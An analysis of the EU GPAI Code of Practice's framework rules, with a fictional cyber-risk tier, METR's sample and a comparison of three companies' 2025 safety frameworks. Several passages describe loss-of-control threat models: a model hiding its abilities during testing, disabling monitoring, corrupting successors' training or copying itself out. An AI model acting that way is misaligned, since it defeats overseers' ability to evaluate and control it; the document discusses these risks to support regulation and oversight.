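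Vetted customers may get a version of the model with fewer safeguards, but GovAI found that evaluations concentrate on standard releases and cover these trusted-access programmes less consistently. If a tier's mitigations rely on vetting, the company should also assess the risk from customers who pass it.

### Timeline estimates

For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Strong security can take a long time to build, and the estimate gives the company and the AI Office some warning of when the company will need it.

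The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other providers. The company must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties, and must use its best efforts to gather relevant information by monitoring models already on the market.

METR's sample has a template with blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the company estimates a 10 per cent chance that it will have such a model. This date is more useful for planning than the 50th percentile, because a company that prepares for the 50th will be late about half the time.

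Companies may hesitate to put such forecasts in writing because they reveal information about future products. According to the Code's recitals, the AI Office must keep this information confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, and both sides understand that statements about future developments may change. A wrong forecast should therefore not count as a breach in itself. But if a company's forecasts repeatedly gave dates that were too late, the AI Office would have good reason to question the company's assumptions.

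### Outside influence on the decision to proceed

The company must state in its Framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model, and if so, by what process. This requirement excludes the results of independent evaluations, because other parts of the Code deal with them.

The item on outside input is probably the easiest to satisfy, because a company that gives outsiders no say can simply state that. The item is more informative when a company has given an outsider a formal role. For instance, one tier in METR's sample requires a third-party organisation to approve the argument that a model will not sabotage the company. A company that adopted this rule would have to explain how the approval works and what happens if the third party refuses. The Model Report then records whether outside input affected the decision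 on a particular model.

### Responsibility for managing risk

The Framework must also describe who is responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four roles and describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient if it is appropriate for the company's risks:

| Role | Task | Who holds it under that arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Oversee the company's risk processes | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council or board |
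| Risk ownership | Manage the risks from the models and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product |
| Risk support and monitoring | Support and check the risk processes, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who is not in charge of that work, such as a chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | Give the supervisory board, or another independent body, assurance that the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

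The main safeguard is the separation of risk ownership from risk monitoring. A head of research knows the models well and can change how the company builds them, but also has reasons to want the next one finished. The executive who checks the risk processes must therefore have no responsibility for research or products. Smaller companies have more freedom. For example, they may give oversight to a single board member, and the supervisory board may assess the processes itself.

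A company may organise itself differently, but it must then show that its own arrangement defines the responsibilities clearly enough. Measure 8.1 gives limited guidance on this and relies on expressions such as "as suitable" and "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, concentrates on this measure as the one most in need of clarification. The report interprets the text by its ordinary wording, context and purpose, and applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a provision should have a practical effect). It also compares the measure with best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers companies a detailed checklist.

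The checklist came more than fifteen months after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so companies had to write their first Frameworks without it. The report also covers, in less depth, the other two measures in Commitment 8, on resources and on a healthy risk culture. Measure 1.1 does not list resources or risk culture as separate items, although they could belong in the general description if it extends to governance.

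The Commission has published guidance material on at least one other part of the Code. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. It is relevant to the evidence behind a company's decisions rather than to the list in Measure 1.1.

### How the company updates the document

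Finally, the Framework must describe how the company will update it and how it will determine that a new version is confirmed. A version is confirmed when it has received the approvals the company's governance rules require. The deadline for sending it to the AI Office runs from confirmation, so it has to be clear whose approval is final. If a safety committee approved an update in March and the board approved it in May, a vague rule would let the company argue over which date counted.

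Each update must include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what the company changed and why. The AI Office can use these to tell whether a company raised a threshold because of new evidence or because its next model was about to cross it.

### An invented entry for cyber offence

The fictional entry below shows how the items fit together. In it, the company's best model succeeds in half of its attempts at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert 10 hours. The thresholds for tiers 1 and 2 and many of the mitigations come from METR's November 2025 sample, and the rest is invented. METR describes level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale as protection against most malicious attackers and level 4 as protection against sophisticated state-level ones.

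| | Tier 1 (reached) | Tier 2 (not reached) | Tier 3 (not reached) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Carries out damaging attacks alone, for no more than human experts would cost | Carries out attacks lasting several days across multiple systems | Takes control of a well-defended power network without human help |
| Test | Solves 8-hour challenges in half of its attempts | Solves 40-hour challenges in half of its attempts | Succeeds at least once in 20 attempts on a replica network with a professional team defending it |
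| Security before development | RAND level 3 | RAND level 4 | RAND level 5 |
| Internal use | The company logs all cyber-related use | Only vetted staff, on systems isolated from the company's network | Only defensive projects that the board has approved |
| Release | Identity checks for advanced cyber functions, filters and monitoring for misuse | Only vetted organisations, with limits on use and a direct line to national cyber authorities | None |

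**Acceptance.** The company accepts the cyber risk only if it has put in place every mitigation for the highest tier the model has reached, and if hired testers have failed to get around the filters in 500 hours of trying. It justifies this by arguing that a tier 1 model mostly saves time for attackers who already have the skills, and that identity checks deter many other attackers.

As a safety margin, the company treats tiers 1 and 2 as reached when a model can solve challenges half as long as the threshold. Tier 2 therefore begins at 20 hours instead of 40. Tier 3 has no length threshold, so a single success is enough to reach it.

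**Timeline estimate.** The company has to estimate when it will exceed tier 1. It assumes that the length of the challenges its models can solve grows exponentially. If that length doubles every *d* months, the time until a model with a current length of 10 hours reaches a threshold of *L* hours is:

*t* = *d* × log₂(*L* / 10)

With the safety margin, *L* is 20 and one doubling remains, so *t* equals *d*. From its earlier models, the company estimates a 10 per cent chance that the doubling time is 4 months or less, a 50 per cent chance of 6 months or less, and a 90 per cent chance of 10 months or less. These are also its probabilities of reaching tier 2 within 4, 6 and 10 months. Without the margin, two doublings would remain and each period would be twice as long.

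**Assumptions and uncertainties.** The estimate assumes that the past trend continues, that the training budget stays as planned, and that the challenges resemble real attacks. A new training method could shorten the doubling time. The company also has few challenges longer than 20 hours, so its measurements near tier 2 are rough.

This entry goes beyond the minimum, since the Code requires only one tier above the model's current level. Tier 3 is still useful because without it, the company would have to write a new tier as soon as a model reached tier 2, possibly while preparing a release.

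The AI Office could reasonably question the 50 per cent success rate, because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five, provided the attempts are independent (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). A model with that success rate on 40-hour challenges would fail the test for tier 2 but might still be very useful to a criminal willing to keep trying. The company would have to show that its safety margin covers this case, or lower the required success rate.

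### METR's sample framework

A full Framework would repeat such an entry for every identified risk. METR's sample, which it revised in August and November 2025 to follow the final Code, is a good guide to what the whole document might look like. The November version has eight parts, on risk assessment, mitigations, standards for evaluations, monitoring after release, Model Reports, responsibility, transparency and updates. It also draws on SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, so that one document could serve under both sets of rules. A key marks which passages come from Measure 1.1 or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither.

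METR added much that Measure 1.1 does not list. In the August version, it marked as optional the suggested evaluations, the disaster scenarios, and the parts on Model Reports and transparency. The scenarios include a self-spreading program that attacks critical systems and a model that hides its abilities during testing. The Code requires companies to develop such scenarios, but as part of their risk assessment.

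The Code prescribes neither the tiers nor their mitigations, so METR also had to write its own, and METR warns that its mitigations may be insufficient. In the August version, a model reaches the tier for chemical and biological weapons if it significantly improves a non-expert's chances of developing, acquiring or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. To make this measurable, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had already taken precautions in case the models had crossed similar thresholds. Companies with models at that level need a higher tier, which METR mentions but does not define.

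METR leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of this tier because it expects radiological weapons to kill relatively few people and considers nuclear material so hard to obtain that AI would not make the difference. Both arguments are plausible, but the specified risk includes these weapons, so a company that copied the tier would have to justify the omission in its Framework.

For loss of control, the August version has two tiers, one for research and one for sabotage. A model reaches the research tier if it can complete, in half of its attempts, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. It reaches the sabotage tier if it could sabotage critical processes inside the company, for example by disabling the monitoring or secretly corrupting the training of its successors. A company can test a model against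 the numbers in the research tier, but it would still have to devise a test for each of the unacceptable outcomes listed in the sabotage tier.

In August, METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, to be filled in later, although it suggested mitigations such as publishing the instructions that a company gives its model. A signatory may not leave the tier undefined, because manipulation is one of the four risks for which tiers are compulsory. Defining the tier is difficult partly because the risk is hard to measure. A company can test whether a model persuades individual volunteers, but the specified risk concerns whole populations and powerful decision-makers, on whom it can hardly experiment.

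The August version also leaves blank the timeline estimates, the reasons for the trigger points, the role of outsiders and the names of the responsible officers. METR could turn most of the Code's procedures into standard wording that any company might adopt, but these items depend on a company's own models, plans and staff. The AI Office is also likely to learn the most from these parts of an individual Framework. METR said in November that it did not believe its sample was state of the art, the standard Commitment 1 sets for the real document.

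## How the Framework is applied, reviewed and sent to the AI Office

Once a company has a Framework, Measure 1.2 of the Code commits it to carrying the Framework out, and Measure 1.3 to keeping it current. The final text by Samwald and colleagues provides for three kinds of check, two on individual models and one on the Framework itself:

| | Lighter evaluation | Full assessment | Framework assessment |
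|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model's capabilities and behaviour | All systemic risks from one model | The company's rules and its record of following them |
| When | At each trigger point | Before release, after material changes, and every six months for the most capable models | Every 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds |
| What the AI Office receives | Nothing at the time | The Model Report or an update to it | Any resulting update to the Framework |

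### Lighter evaluations during a model's life

A company runs lighter evaluations at the trigger points set in its Framework. These can be automated and need not meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the Code, which apply to the tests in a full assessment. Under those standards, testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the company's risk scenarios could. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly. Testers need relevant expertise and enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Qualified outsiders must normally test the model as well.

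A company that spent twenty business days on thorough testing every time it doubled the training compute would often get its results after the model had improved. Lighter tests make frequent checks practical but are more likely to miss an ability, so a score just below a risk tier may understate what the model can do.

If these tests, monitoring or a serious incident suggest that the risk has grown, the company must broaden or deepen its assessment or begin a full one. The Code doesn't specify how bad a result has to be to require this. The company must also adjust its mitigations as results come in, without waiting for the release.

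In the cyber example, the invented company's second tier begins, with the safety margin, at hacking challenges that take an expert 20 hours. Suppose its next model, tested automatically halfway through training, solves 16-hour challenges in half of its attempts. The model is still in tier 1, but the company can reasonably foresee that the finished model will be in tier 2. Under Measure 4.2, a company must act when it can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. This company's Framework requires security at RAND's fourth level before the company develops a tier 2 model, so it would have to pause training until it had that security, or change its plans for the model.

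### Monitoring after release

After release, a company must watch for signs that a risk has become unacceptable. The Code's examples include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If the company offers its own products built on the model, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model in those products too.

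Analysing real-world use can complement evaluations and contribute to risk assessments because it can reveal risks that tests before release did not. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office explained this on 17 July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the office chairs to help them apply the Code consistently. The method works best for models that customers reach through the company's own servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it where the company can't monitor its use, so the company has to rely more on public sources and reports from others.

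The company must also give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the model, including:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- the model's written reasoning, where it exists
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone got around them.

The company chooses the evaluators, but it must publish its criteria for assessing applications. It may not sue evaluators, block their accounts or otherwise retaliate against them if they follow certain rules. It also may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Without these protections, an evaluator who depends on the company for access might hesitate to publish bad news. But the Code does not define an "adequate number" of evaluators, so a company could admit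 very few.

### The four steps of a full assessment

A full assessment follows a cycle:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists the systemic risks that the model could pose, including the four specified ones, and develops scenarios for how each might cause harm.
2. **Analyse each risk.** It gathers outside information, such as incident records and expert opinion, and tests the model to the standards of Appendix 3. It then works out how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a description such as "moderate".
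3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** It applies the acceptance criteria in its Framework, with a safety margin, to each risk and to the overall risk.
4. **Mitigate and repeat.** If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safety or security mitigations and starts again from the first step.

Starting again from the first step makes sense even when the company has only added a safeguard, because a safeguard can create problems of its own. For example, the Code's rules for Model Reports mention that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make it harder to spot such behaviour later. The company can reuse any earlier results that are still appropriate, so a second round may be much shorter than the first.

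Suppose the invented company has improved its security and finished its model. More thorough testing shows that the model solves 24-hour challenges in half of its attempts, which puts it in tier 2. The company limits the release to vetted organisations, as its Framework requires, but hired testers get around the filters after 300 hours. The company accepts the cyber risk only if testers fail for 500 hours, so it has to strengthen the filters and have them tested again. It can probably reuse its analysis of biological weapons, unless the new filters also affect how the model answers questions about biology.

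The Code sets no limit on the number of rounds. The company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it finds the risks acceptable. If the model is already on the market, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary.

Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, so the clauses about rivals in companies' 2025 frameworks are hard to reconcile with it. The AI Office has not ruled such clauses out, but CADE reported that at the July 2026 meeting it told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A signatory that relied on one would presumably still have to justify why the resulting risk was acceptable, since Measure 4.2 requires risk to be found acceptable in every case.

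The Code explicitly requires a full assessment before a company places a model on the market, but not before the company's own staff start using it. Measure 4.2 also applies to internal use, so the company must still judge the risk acceptable, but it may rely on lighter tests. This is a weakness particularly for loss of control, because a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems before any customer has access to it.

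### What makes a new full assessment necessary

After release, the company must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code takes these grounds from Measure 7.6, on updating the Model Report, and gives five examples:

- One of the conditions under which the company said its justification would fail has come about.
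- The model's capabilities or behaviour have changed materially, or will, for example because of further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different products, or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

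If the company changes the model deliberately, it must complete the assessment before it offers the changed version on the market. This would apply, for instance, to a company that wants to give its model control of users' computers, if the new tool materially changes what the model can do. For events outside the company's control, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". The meaning of that phrase could be disputed if attackers found a way around the safeguards of a widely used model. The company must still mitigate risks in the meantime, so it could not leave the vulnerability unaddressed while it completed the assessment.

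A company must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. A model released on 6 July 2026 would need one by 6 January 2027. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. Whether a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" also affects whether the company has to publish anything about its Framework.

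### Reviewing the Framework

A company can assess every model exactly as its Framework prescribes and still miss a danger if the Framework is out of date. Measure 1.3 therefore requires a Framework assessment every 12 months, counted from the placing of the model on the market. The assessment is due earlier if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the adequacy of its Framework or its adherence to it, or will do so. The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

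- **Changes in development.** The company will materially change how it develops models, and can reasonably foresee that this will make the risks from at least one of them unacceptable.
- **Incidents.** A serious incident or near miss has occurred that probably indicates unacceptable risks from at least one of the company's models. It may have involved a similar model from another developer.
- **Changes in risk.** The risks from at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for example because safeguards have become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities.

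Under the second example, one company's accident can oblige its competitors to review their own Frameworks. A company therefore has to follow what happens to comparable models at other companies, although it can only act on the information available to it.

The 12-month rule is ambiguous for a company with several models, because the period runs from the placing of "the model" on the market but the Framework covers all of the company's models. The safer course is to count from the first release and hold a review at least once a year after that. If each release restarted the 12 months, a company that released a model every six months would never owe a review. This would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. Counting from the first release, a signatory that released its first model under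 the new rules in August 2025 would have owed its first review in August 2026, the month in which the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

**Adequacy.** The company must first assess whether its processes and measures are appropriate for the risks from its models, considering how it develops, releases and uses them now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. The Framework's timeline estimates help with this. The invented company originally estimated a 90 per cent chance of reaching tier 2 within 10 months. A review at the time of that estimate would have had to check whether the company could meet the tier 2 security requirements in time, even though all its existing models were still in tier 1.

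The company must record any past lapses in following the Framework and the reasons for them. It must also identify any measures it needs to take to keep following the Framework, and plan remedies where further lapses are likely.

The Code has no exception for trivial lapses, so a company would have to record even a three-day delay like the one Anthropic reported in 2024. If a company ran a lighter evaluation three weeks late because its testing team was short of staff, it would have to record the delay and the reason. If the team was still too small, the company would also need a plan to fix the shortage, for example by hiring more testers or moving people from other work.

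After the assessment, the signatory must update the Framework without undue delay if needed to keep it current. The changelog may be the AI Office's best source on what the review found. A signatory may respond to a lapse by changing the rule, as Anthropic did in 2024, but it must give the AI Office its reasons along with the new text.

The AI Office can probably obtain the assessment itself if it asks. Under Measure 10.1, a company must keep track of its risk management processes, measures and key decisions so that it can show the office, on request, that it has followed the Code. A record of lapses and remedies fits that description. But the office would have to know to ask, and the company does not have to announce when a review uncovers a problem.

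A Framework can also become outdated without any change at the company, because it must remain at least state of the art and an advance in safety research elsewhere may require an update. The Code will probably change more slowly. The European Commission says the AI Office plans to review it at least every two years. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the drafting chairs also asked for a way to make emergency updates in rare cases.

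### The deadlines

The company must confirm its first Framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of the model under Article 52(1) or two weeks before it places the model on the market, whichever is earlier. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirmation.

The table shows two cases in which a provider notifies the Commission on Monday 1 June 2026. All the dates are Mondays.

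| | Launch on 6 July | Launch on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks after notification | 29 June | 29 June |
| Two weeks before launch | 22 June | 31 August |
| Latest date for confirmation | 22 June | 29 June |
| Latest date for access | 29 June | 6 July |
| Time from that date to launch | 1 week | 10 weeks |

If the launch is on 6 July, the two-week limit comes first. If it is on 14 September, the four-week limit comes first and expires on 29 June, although the two-week limit alone would allow until the end of August. The two limits fall on the same day when the launch is exactly six weeks after notification, which here would be 13 July.

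The five business days run from the date the company actually confirms the Framework, even if it does so early. If it confirmed the Framework on Wednesday 10 June, access would be due by 17 June in both cases. The Code does not define a business day, so in the September case an American company might count Friday 3 July 2026 as a public holiday and conclude that the deadline was 7 July, though 6 July would be safer.

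A company may have to notify while it is still training the model, because it allocates the computing power in advance, according to recital 112 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). If it learned on 18 May that the model would cross the threshold, it would have to notify within two weeks, by 1 June, and confirm its Framework within another four, by 29 June, possibly with months of training left. The company would therefore have to set its risk tiers before it knows how capable the finished model will be, when it is less tempted to fit the tiers to the results.

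The two-week limit matters most for companies that notify late. A company that notified on 1 June and launched on 10 June would have needed a confirmed Framework by 27 May, five days before it notified.

The Code is less clear about how these deadlines apply to a company's later models. By then the company already has a confirmed Framework, so on a literal reading it has met both deadlines. But a new model may require an update, for instance if it reaches the highest tier. The five-day rule applies to updates, but Measure 1.3 sets no date before launch by which the company must confirm them. On this reading, a company could, for example, confirm weaker safeguards on the day of a launch, Monday 14 September, and not send the AI Office the new text until 21 September. On a stricter reading, the company must confirm the version that will govern a new model at least two weeks before the model's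 launch. This fits the purpose of the deadline better, but the Code does not state it plainly.

The deadlines also do not cover models that the Commission designates as having systemic risk after they are already on the market. The provider may never have notified the Commission under Article 52(1), and it is too late to confirm the Framework two weeks before launch. The Code sets no other date for the Framework.

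The European Commission said that, during the first year of the rules, the AI Office would treat signatories that did not immediately meet every commitment as acting in good faith. It would work with them towards full compliance and not accuse them of violating the Act. That period ended on 2 August 2026, after all the confirmation and access dates in the table but before the September launch.

### Notice without approval

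The company approves its Framework before informing the AI Office. The Code does not require the company to get the office's approval or wait for its comments. In the July case above, the office might receive the Framework one week before the launch, and the company could go ahead without a reply, but it could not treat the office's silence as approval.

This arrangement leaves responsibility with the company, which knows its models best, and avoids the prior approval that providers feared during the drafting. But the AI Office may discover a serious weakness in a Framework only just before the model reaches the public, or afterwards. It then has to rely on its enforcement powers, which include running its own evaluations, as Martino Lena noted in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026).

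The disclosure rules are stricter for the Framework than for the Model Report in two respects. A company may redact a Model Report where national security laws require it, but Measure 1.4 has no such exception for the Framework. A company may also deliver a Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, but there is no equivalent extension for the Framework. The difference is reasonable, since a Model Report contains detailed test results that may be sensitive or take time to compile, while a Framework mostly describes procedures.

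### The public summary

Under Measure 10.2, a company must publish a summary of its Framework, and of updates to it, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may leave out anything whose publication would make its safety or security mitigations less effective, as well as sensitive commercial information. For example, a company could omit the details of how its filters detect dangerous requests, or when it expects to have a more capable model.

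The Code gives no examples of when publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. There are good arguments that publication often will be necessary. Businesses that build on a model need to know which risks its developer has considered, and independent researchers can only point out a badly chosen risk tier if they can see it. A company could answer that its Model Report summaries already give outsiders enough information, or that it can brief its business customers privately.

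Even when a Framework summary is necessary, the Code sets no deadline for it and does not list what it must contain. A Model Report summary, by contrast, must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations. A company could satisfy the wording of Measure 10.2 with a short Framework summary that omits the numbers in its tiers, although such a summary might not serve the purpose that made publication necessary.

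A company need not publish a Framework summary at all if every one of its models is "similarly safe or safer". To claim this status for a model, the company compares it with a safe reference model, risk by risk. The reference must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have passed a full assessment whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The company must know the reference model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

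- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

A leading developer will rarely qualify for the exemption, because its newest model usually scores higher than its predecessors and one such model rules out the exemption. The exemption is more useful to a company whose models all stay behind an established one. That company must still have detailed knowledge of the reference model. The Code presumes that a company has this knowledge of its own models and of any model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A company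 that can only use a competitor's model through a paid service would find it hard to show that it knows enough.

The status can also lapse. If new evidence shows that the reference model is not safe, the company has six months to find another suitable reference model or meet all the requirements from which the comparison had exempted it. If the company had published nothing because of the comparison, those requirements would include publishing a Framework summary where necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

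## What the 2025 company frameworks already covered and what they lacked

When the Code appeared in July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a company framework that covered most of the items in Measure 1.1. None of the three could have been submitted to the AI Office as a complete Framework, because they all lacked a risk tier for harmful manipulation, an estimate of when a model would pass the next tier, and a rule for judging overall risk.

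The table compares the Code with the versions in force that month of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The last two rows cover the adherence review in Measure 1.3 and the AI Office's access under Measure 1.4.

| Requirement in the Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
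| Description of risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes, described as exploratory |
| Trigger points, with reasons | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, with reasons | Automated tests before each covered release; earlier only if forecasts and threat models justify it | "Regular" tests of the most powerful models; no interval |
| Tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Two | Two for biological and chemical weapons; none for nuclear or radiological | One |
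| Tiers for cyber offence | None; capability under study | Two | Two |
| Tiers for loss of control | Two for automated AI research | Two for AI self-improvement; self-replication and undermining of safeguards under study | Two exploratory ones for undermining human control; two for AI research |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | None | None | None |
| Rule for accepting each risk and the overall risk | Required safeguards for each threshold; no overall rule | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm in each area; no overall rule | Safety case for each misuse threshold reached; no overall rule |
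| Mitigations at each tier | ASL-3 set out; ASL-4 left to a later update | Examples for High; at Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Security level for each misuse threshold; nothing yet for the second level of undermining control |
| Timeline estimates | Informal forecasts of test results up to the next full assessment | None | None |
| Outside influence on decisions | May consult experts first; shares decisions with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | May ask independent experts for opinions | Involves outside experts "as needed" |
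| Responsibility for risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board informed before release | Leadership decides on a staff group's advice; board can reverse | Internal councils approve response plans |
| Updating the document | Board approves; changelog | Leadership approves; yearly review; changelog | Periodic review; no approving body named |
| Yearly adherence review | By a third party, about once a year, on procedure only | None scheduled; investigates suspected breaches | A council reviews implementation "periodically" |
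| Unredacted access for a regulator | Policy public, except a list of specific weapons capabilities | Document public; no further access promised | Document public; aims to tell governments about some unmitigated risks |

Anthropic's trigger points came closest to the Code's because the company gave both numbers and reasons. For example, it used months as the unit for improvements made after training because it could not measure their effect. But its numbers determined when a full assessment was due. The Code requires trigger points for lighter tests, which Anthropic ran "routinely", without a schedule. OpenAI tested mainly before release, although its rules also covered major agents that only its own staff would use.

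### Risks without a tier

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, three months before the Code required a tier for manipulation. Its framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company concluded that persuasion fell outside this definition and left it to its product rules, which ban using its products to manipulate political views. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in a footnote but considered it too poorly understood to make a commitment. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute shows that Google DeepMind also had no category for manipulation until it added one in September 2025.

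Both companies' reasons have some force, but a signatory cannot use them to leave the risk out.

Anthropic also had no cyber threshold, so it lacked tiers for two of the four specified risks. It was still studying whether models that could carry out sophisticated attacks needed stronger safeguards, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. This does make testing harder, but the Code's tier has to cover these weapons too.

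All three companies had tiers for loss of control, although most of these concerned the speed of AI research. Anthropic's upper threshold is the clearest example of a number in any of the documents. A model reaches it if AI makes two years' progress in one, compared with the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace as a 35-fold yearly increase in effective compute, made up of three factors:

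4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

Two such years in one would be 35², which is 1,225 and which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

Google DeepMind also gave a doubling of the pace, compared with 2020 to 2024, as an example of reaching its lower research threshold. At that threshold it recommended security at RAND's third level, whereas Anthropic wanted at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop thieves working for a state. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a research agent better than any human scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubling would not meet the second test. The same doubling could therefore lead to three different responses, and the Code would allow all three because each company defines its own tiers.

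A tier based on the pace of research is also triggered late, because a company can only measure the acceleration once it is under way. OpenAI called its own version a "lagging indicator" for this reason. The Code requires tiers defined by capability, so a signatory would also need an earlier test. Anthropic had one, a checkpoint for models that can complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

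### Security below the Code's minimum

Two of the companies' security standards probably fell short of the Code. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covered, defining them as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to copy the weights. The Code requires security goals to cover insider threats and makes no exception for those with the most access.

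Google DeepMind recommended RAND's second security level for models that reached its weapons and cyber thresholds. For the weapons threshold, it reasoned that the people most likely to misuse a model have few resources and would struggle to steal it. But a better-equipped group could steal the model and pass it on, and the Code requires protection at least against capable criminal groups. Google DeepMind also said its actual security might often exceed the recommended levels, so it may have met the Code's requirement in practice.

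### No rule for acceptable risk

Anthropic aimed to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" it, and Google DeepMind to bring it to an "appropriate level". OpenAI at least specified how severe a harm had to be, but not how likely such a harm could be before its leadership would refuse to release a model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company frameworks typically have no explicit numerical risk thresholds, and most cover only some kinds of risk.

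A company that states no limit still sets one when it chooses its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues argue that an unstated limit is hard for outsiders to examine, and that writing it down would make any later weakening visible.

Judging each area separately can also hide the total risk. Suppose a company accepted a 1 per cent yearly chance of severe harm from each of the four specified risks. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one such harm would be about 3.9 per cent a year (1 − 0.99⁴). None of the three documents included a step for estimating the total risk.

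In the companies' defence, there was no consensus in March 2025 on what counts as an acceptable level of risk (METR, 2025). The Code does not define an acceptable level either, but it requires each signatory to do so in writing.

### Timeline estimates

Anthropic came closest to making the forecasts the Code requires. In each full assessment, its staff had to estimate how much better the model would do on the same tests by the next assessment, allowing for further training and better ways of drawing out its abilities. These forecasts were informal, covered only the period up to the next assessment, and included no date for reaching a threshold.

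OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its systems would "soon" be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm, and it promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds meant to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next tests. Both arrangements require staff to think ahead, so they may well have had private estimates. The Code requires companies to write these estimates down for the AI Office, though not for the public.

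### Who checks the decisions

None of the three documents kept the executive who monitors risk out of research and product work, as the arrangement in Measure 8.1 does.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had a clearly defined job. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 75 per cent for having a dedicated risk executive, while the median company scored zero. But the same officer approved training and release decisions, oversaw the policy's implementation and received reports of breaches. Anthropic partly made up for this by letting complaints about the officer's own conduct go to the board.

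OpenAI's leadership appointed the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and could decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee fits the Code's oversight role better. Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve its response plans but did not say who sat on them, so readers could not tell whether the councils were independent of the product teams.

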